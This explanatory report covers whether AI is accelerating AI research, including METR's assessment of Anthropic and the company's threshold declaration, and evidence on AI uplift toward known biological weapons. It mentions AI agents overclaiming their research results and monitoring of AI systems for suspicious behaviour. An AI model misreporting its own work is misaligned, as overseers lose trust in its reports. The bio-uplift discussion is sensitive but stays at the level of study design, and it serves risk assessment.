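Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AI will transform the world quickly, also helped run the test. But the verdicts weren't close, and the team published its reviews and, for one of the two papers, the agent's full logs. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators had given a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance,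 so failure had not seemed certain.

Some papers by AI systems have passed ordinary peer review. In 2025, for example, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored well enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. This is weak evidence against the result above, because peer review is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one in.

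Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, tests whether agents can discover a training technique as good as one that people recently invented. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the tested models had never seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Its subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a reason for caution about any index in which models rate their own work.

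The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Epoch chose a technique that had worked, and human researchers also try many ideas that fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have reached 15% either. But a system that builds a successor on its own needs to find some ideas that work, even if most of its attempts fail.

Running more agents is one way to find more of them. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study in which 936 agents spent 12 weeks on AI research and published 936 studies. People chose only the broad themes. In blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

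Twenty percent of 936 is still about 187 studies with something new in them, produced in three months. But the lower scores for significance suggest that many of the new ideas were minor. Without human direction, the agents tended to converge on small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

The newest models also still fall short of human employees in ordinary work. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

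### Why open-ended research is harder

In a well-specified task, someone else has already decided the goal and how to measure it. For example, if the task is "Make this code faster without breaking it", the agent can try a change, measure the running time and keep the change if the code still works and runs faster. It doesn't need good judgment about which changes to try, because bad ones are easy to discard and it can make thousands of attempts. Developers can also train models on such tasks, since a computer can reward every success.

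Open-ended research has no simple measure of progress, such as time taken. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives worse answers in long conversations has to decide which explanations are worth testing, and what result would rule each of them out. If the first experiment finds nothing, the explanation may be wrong, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. An agent that can't tell which is the case will drop good ideas and keep bad ones, as the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did.

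A model can be strong in one of these two kinds of skill and weak in the other on the same test. METR gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test them. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

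A reliable automatic judge of research would remove much of the difference, because developers could then train models to do good research the way they train them to write working code. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint of such a judge in their results. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, although they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise good work.

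Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose the better of the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April.

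However, the researcher had chosen badly in all of those cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher chooses badly in one decision out of five. A model whose suggestions win 64% of the time when the researcher chose badly and 20% of the time otherwise would make the better choice in about 29% of all decisions. It would be useful for advice, but a company that let it make every decision would be worse off.

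How much this matters depends on how much of AI progress requires open-ended research. Anthropic argues that large breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. That is plausible for a modest successor. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But helping to train a smaller model is still a long way from building a model better than itself. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* leaves open whether the weakness hinders recursive self-improvement at all.

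The best outside view of a frontier company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI affects the company's pace mostly by assisting researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Readers can't check those signs because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

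AI progress could become extremely fast before any AI system builds its successor alone. If agents can carry out any experiment a person describes, one good researcher could direct as many agents as the company has chips to run.

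## Is AI already speeding up AI research enough to meet a threshold?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the AI research threshold in its policy. Zinner reports that the company based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on anything it had observed in current models. No other developer appears to have made such a declaration.

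Anthropic used the policy's second test, which is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, with automated research as a plausible and substantial cause. Applying this test requires measuring how fast the company's models are improving and how fast they used to improve, then working out how much of the difference is due to AI. METR had just attempted this, with staff working inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and published its assessment on November 5.

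### Measuring the acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a baseline period. METR measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, then estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 and divided the later rate by the earlier one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's best model scored 120 in April 2024, 135 in October 2025 and 155 in October 2026. The score rose by 15 points in the first 18 months, or 10 points a year, and by 20 points in the next year, so the acceleration factor is 20/10, or 2. Because each point on the index stands for roughly the same proportional improvement, gaining twice as many points a year means making two years' progress in one, which is the kind of doubling the threshold requires.

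In METR's main analysis, the factor is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is wide partly because a year is a short time to measure a slope. In the example, a final score of 152 instead of 155 would lower the factor to 1.7.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, METR had data on three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR dated each one by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 in the safety report for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

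### A steeper line or a single jump

A company could get the same scores without permanently speeding up. If its models gained 10 points in a single jump and otherwise kept to their old pace of 10 points a year, they would also go from 135 to 155 in a year, but they would gain only 10 points the year after.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked to some people like a leap of this sort. Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case later models could fall back towards the old trend. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own scores look better than independent ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam recalculated Mythos Preview's score to make it comparable with public scores, and he thinks the record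 shows that the rate of progress has not kept climbing.

Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the change was a one-time jump. He thinks the internal models rule this out, because they continue along the steeper line after Mythos Preview. METR also found that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

But a change can last without continuing to grow. Scores could give a factor of about 2 over one year whether they rise steadily at twice the old rate or curve upwards, so Naam could be right that the pace is no longer increasing even if METR is right that it has doubled. This matters for the threshold because Anthropic's policy also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. METR saw indications that some growth rates had recently risen further, and lists them among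 the reasons its estimate may be too low.

### How much the factor depends on the method

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for uncertainty in which models to include or in how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. When METR varied the assumed distribution, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

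The assumed spread of task difficulty can greatly change how large a model's improvement appears. Suppose an old model improved on its predecessor by going from 50% to 60% on a test, and a new model went from 90% to 95%. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the new model's step is half as large as the old one's. If difficulty follows a bell curve, with many medium tasks and a few very hard ones, the last few tasks cover a wide range of difficulty, and the new model's step is about 1.4 times as large. Recent models score near the top of many tests, so the assumption mostly affects the recent slope. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which will make this problem worse.

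The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the two explanations METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

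METR's overall judgement therefore allows a wider range than its confidence interval. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They relied on the index and on other evidence, much of it confidential. Some colleagues on the project disagreed.

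A slow baseline could also produce a high factor. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company in the example gained 10 points a year during a slow period but would normally have gained 13, then 20 points a year is about 1.5 times its normal pace. Anthropic's policy guards against this by also requiring a comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress without AI. METR bases its headline figure on one earlier period, so a factor of 2 on its measure does not automatically meet the threshold.

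### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The agents that failed at open-ended research for Kirgis and colleagues did all of the engineering competently, so AI can progress at engineering without progressing as much at open-ended research.

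METR says the index could also err in the other direction, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. And an acceleration confined to well-specified tasks would still be serious, because these include most of writing software and breaking into computers, and much of the work of making training runs more efficient. The limitation to well-specified tasks is a stronger objection to forecasts that the acceleration will reinforce itself, since those depend on whether AI improves at the parts of research that still slow people down.

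### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

More computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic has used more of it every year, but the earlier trend already includes that steady growth, so computing power could explain the acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, and it is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration. The same conclusion applies to the suggestion that Mythos Preview was merely an unusually large model. It doesn't apply to the chips that researchers use for experiments, which METR examined separately as a possible bottleneck.

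Other causes are harder to rule out. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is stronger for a single breakthrough, which would produce one jump, than for hiring, because new researchers stay and keep contributing. One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

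Another interviewee described how AI could have the same effect. Researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI assistance they now try far more. This would speed up progress a lot if many of the skipped ideas were nearly as good as the ones people tried, but less if researchers had already been choosing the best ideas.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share.

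Even if both of METR's central estimates are right, they may not meet the threshold. In the example, progress rose from 10 points a year to 20. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, it added 8 points and other causes added 2, so the company would now be gaining 12 points a year without AI. Its actual pace is twice the old one but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double the rate without AI.

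This calculation assumes that progress would have continued at its old pace without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed, and AI would then deserve more of the credit. The policy requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at 1.7 the company might fall short. But automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% easily satisfies that. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

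### The twelvefold productivity polls

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster AI made them at their own work. In October, the average for the most capable internal model was about 12 times, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because one person's speed is different from the company's. In the made-up company discussed earlier, researchers had to become nine times as productive to double the pace of progress, since they still had to share the same chips. A true twelvefold gain in individual productivity would therefore be compatible with progress about twice as fast, and METR describes the surveys and interviews as consistent with a doubling. But this evidence can't establish that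 progress doubled, because people who overestimated their gains several times over could have given the same answers.

METR (2026) ran its own survey in May and concluded that the worst problem with self-reports is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Redwood Research argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the earlier fourfold figure had no clear meaning. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give them up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Few people answering a quick poll are likely to have that comparison in mind.

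In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI systems write longer code for the same job, or code that people would not have bothered to write before, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

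### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had about two and a half full-time staff on the project. Besides the index, Anthropic gave them:

- past data on the efficiency of its algorithms and the strength of its models at different stages of training
- staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to progress
- spending on AI agents, and the amount of code that the company and some research teams produced
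- forecasts of a future model's results, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with important staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject also met often with METR's staff. METR describes its access as unprecedented and says it exceeded expectations. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

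In exchange, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

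Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that other companies could learn from them how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods behind the acceleration. It is weaker for summary figures, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. A rival would learn from these that faster progress is possible, which might be useful, but not how to achieve it.

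METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The redactions weaken the finding further, because outsiders can't examine the details.

### METR's ties to the companies it assesses

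METR depends on AI companies for access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies let it use their models for free. At Anthropic, METR used this free access mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

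Dependence on access is probably the larger problem, because a company can decline to invite a critic back. METR itself says that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, had proposed this allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

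There is some evidence that METR's ties have not stopped it from being critical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It particularly criticised the staff survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own finding also does not seem to reflect what it expected, since Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

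It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of rapid progress might appeal to investors just before a share sale, but it brings the company closer to obligations under its own policy.

### From "less than two" to "met"

Anthropic's published position changed quickly in the three months before the declaration.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report, covering the period to July 15 | AI has accelerated research by less than a factor of 2 |
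| October 26 | First filing for the sale of shares | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment to the filing | Anthropic has already missed an acceleration in this way, and may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic may plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15 |
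| November 9 | Safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

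Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but they give very different impressions when the threshold is 2. If an estimate of 1.97 were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be just under one half. Anthropic had reasons to think the estimate was too high, so it put the chance lower. This is how METR could find it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July 15, while most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

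The cause of the acceleration was also uncertain. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the acceleration of 2025, but it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. A speedup of just over 2x would not have met the threshold if AI had contributed little to it.

A company that wanted to act before it reached 2 would need to set a lower action level, as in the invented example with the 30-point safety margin. With measurement errors as large as METR's, an action level of 1.5 would not be too cautious. Anthropic would then have had to act by August at the latest, according to the figures in its own private report.

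The documents of November 9 and 10 can both be right because they address different questions. In the safety report, Anthropic assessed one model, Mythos 5.2, and found that it did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. In the filing, it assessed how fast its whole series of models was improving, including models it had not yet built. The policy allows Anthropic to consider future models because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects.

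Suppose the scores of existing models give an acceleration factor of 1.9, and adding Anthropic's forecasts for its next two models raises it to 2.2. Anthropic could then declare the threshold met because it expects progress to double, even though existing models don't yet show a doubling. It would have good reason not to wait, because benchmark scores show a doubling only after the research that caused it has been done.

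Outsiders can't check this kind of declaration as they could one based on test scores. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in its filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Forecasts for future models were also part of the evidence that METR could not publish. A company that declares a threshold met on these grounds deserves some credit, since it takes on extra duties voluntarily. But outsiders couldn't challenge the company if it used the same private forecasts to conclude that it had not met a threshold.

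### What Anthropic has done since

Two days after the declaration, Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, the company wrote that it was still assessing the data and the declaration's implications. It warned that as AI does more of the company's research, staff may lose track of processes, which would then become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

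Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to have AI search its AI development logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also aims to be better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its reward programmes combined. On November 5, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and where the company stands against its policy.

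When Amodei announced on November 30 that training of the next model would be delayed, he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and now assesses the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training.

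After Anthropic finishes training a model, it now waits 14 days before using the model to speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026). The three unreleased models that METR studied finished training roughly one to two months apart. At that pace, a two-week wait would take up between a quarter and a half of the time between models, but it would slow research by much less because Anthropic could keep using the previous model. Amodei also wants American law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations. If each of those three models counted as a generation, the required pause would be at least as long as the usual gap between them.

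## Can AI help people without training make a known biological weapon?

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim gives the simplest reason, which is that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and the few who do seldom have the biological expertise. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both cover AI that would supply enough expertise for people with basic training to make a known weapon.

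Companies worry about this group because it is so large. Righetti assumes that there are about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 20 million with science or engineering degrees. If AI brought one in a hundred of the graduates up to the experts' level, the number of people at that level would more than double. Models will probably be able to help with known weapons before they can help with new ones. Someone has already shown that known weapons work, so the attacker only has to copy one, and the model only has to pass on what experts already know.

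To decide whether a model has reached the threshold, a developer has to judge whether its help is significant. Testing this directly would mean letting people build a weapon, so developers rely on substitutes. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models refuse dangerous biological requests, ranks these substitutes by how close they come to real use. Questions about knowledge are the furthest away, research-like tasks are closer, and trials that measure what people can do with a model's help are the closest.

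### Test questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of extremely hard academic questions, including hundreds on biology and medicine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices using AI scored 28% on some of these questions, while the best model working alone scored 21%. The 28% may be too high, because a few participants had found exam questions posted online. Scores like these are weak evidence of danger, since an attacker could look up many of the same facts, and knowing them is a small part of making a weapon.

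Troubleshooting questions come closer to real lab work, because experiments often fail and somebody has to work out why. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has roughly 300 of them. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Someone guessing at random would get about one in 16 of the 4-statement questions right and almost none of the 10-statement questions.

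According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5% with only the internet and 28% with AI. The models available in mid-2025 therefore raised novices from roughly the level of guesswork to slightly above the experts' average.

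The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favors the novices. The novices' scores also come from only ten people, none with a science background, who each answered many questions. But a rise from 5% to 28% is large, and AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks in the study. The exception was a long virology problem, on which participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without. All of them had been given the key scientific paper. This suggests that AI helps largely by finding the right information, although an error in the instructions makes the result less reliable.

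The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, points out that the VCT measures practical virology knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a biological attack from beginning to end, and that it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

### Written plans

In a written-plan trial, novices pretend to be attackers and write down what they would do, some with AI and some without. Experts then score the plans. Anthropic ran trials of this kind in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from AI as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants in some cases.

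*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of an unreleased Amazon model, with 527 non-experts, about 140 of whom worked on biology. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some wrote a plan with the model, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

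Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. The model had to raise at least one score by at least a tenth of its scale, and the gain had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gain also had to appear both in plans that people wrote with the model from the start and in plans that they revised with it. No biology score met this standard. Yet experts rated the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, so a model can explain things at an expert's level without making a novice's plan much better than the internet would.

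This rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss a real effect that shows up in only one of the two comparisons. The result also covers only one model. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, since the companies tested different models, but it is harder to reconcile with the study that CSIS cites, in which a frontier model made non-experts much more likely to write a feasible virology protocol. A more basic limitation of all these studies is that nobody carried out the plans, so experts had to guess whether they would work.

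### Laboratory trials

A laboratory trial removes much of the guesswork by having novices do harmless work that needs similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five who had ChatGPT finished the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak misled volunteers in the pilot by repeatedly telling them to press a red button on machines that had none.

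*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked through harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody was allowed to help them. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

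Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. AI users also got further before they gave up or ran out of time. More people completed the step with AI than without it for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

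Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, AI probably helps a little, but it might slightly reduce a novice's chance of success and is unlikely to triple it.

The trial's finding of no significant difference doesn't support even that conclusion, because it mostly reflects that the core sequence was too hard for nearly everyone. When planning the trial, the researchers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the sequence. Actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

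The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could practise with the models at home, which participants weren't allowed to do. The models tested are also more than a year old now, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

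### Whether test questions overstate the danger

The VCT may be a poor guide to danger if AI-assisted novices outscore virologists on it but hardly do better in the laboratory than people with a search engine. Hong and colleagues suggest this could happen because experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

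Results from Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, experts scored 33%, and novices who used AI scored 25%. The novices got only about half the model's score even on a written test, and the gap should be larger in a laboratory, where the user also has to do the work by hand.

SecureBio, which developed the VCT, has published two replies. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The other reply comes from a new analysis of the trial.

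For that analysis, researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that, on one of the hardest tasks, only 29 people in the AI group made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. The original data suggested that 56 had picked the right materials, but many of them had asked for several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. If 12 of the 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count of 12 out of 56. This suggests that poor manual skill was less of an obstacle than it first appeared.

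The rest failed at a step done entirely on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice about it. They say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This weakens the claim that the trial revealed a lasting barrier. It doesn't show that a new trial would find a large uplift, because the 29 who got this step right may have been the most capable participants, and the others might have failed later anyway.

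Test questions are therefore more useful for ruling out a risk than for confirming one. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to help a novice much in a laboratory. But the best models now outscore most virologists, so the questions can no longer rule out the risk for those models, and a high score doesn't show how much a novice would gain.

### The "cannot rule out" decisions

Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July. Both companies said they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but neither claimed to have shown it. Hindustan Times reports that Google also tightened its safeguards that year.

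Each company added safeguards because it lacked convincing evidence that its model was safe, rather than waiting for evidence that the model was dangerous. Its evidence came mostly from test questions and small trials of written plans. Hong and colleagues didn't finish their laboratory work until late August and published it the following February.

Even with the trial's results, the companies could not have ruled out a meaningful effect, because the interval for a typical task includes a doubling. Some critics nonetheless see the trial as proof that the companies overreacted. Unnecessary safeguards annoy customers and slow some research, but a company can relax them later. A company that wrongly leaves them out may discover its mistake only after an attack. Because that mistake could do much more harm, it was reasonable for the companies to act on a modest probability, provided that they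 kept looking for better evidence.

Anthropic now judges that its strongest models have CB-1 capability. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's own tests found that Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", including capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. This is a much stronger claim than the one from 2025. It is plausible, given how much models have improved, but no published laboratory trial yet supports it.

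### From uplift to expected harm

A developer needs more than a precise measure of uplift to estimate how much harm to expect. In GovAI's estimate of that harm, Righetti multiplies six numbers: the number of people of a given type, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those whom nobody would stop, the chance that one of them tries in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

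The table applies the method to science graduates only, using invented round numbers. In the middle column, AI is a very good laboratory coach and enables an extra 10% of them to do the work. In the last column, AI multiplies their ability by 1.4, which is Hong and colleagues' central estimate for a typical task.

| | Without AI | With a very good AI coach | With a 1.4-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
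| Science graduates | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 1% | 11% | 1.4% |
| Share of those whom nobody would stop | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People who could carry out an attack | 50,000 | 550,000 | 70,000 |
| Chance that one of them tries in a given year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
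| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 22,000 | 2,800 |

The coach adds 20,000 expected deaths a year, and the 1.4-fold uplift adds 800. Across the trial's interval, the change ranges from about 500 fewer deaths to about 3,200 more. Applying a result for single tasks to a whole attack is crude, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which kind of evidence a developer believes.

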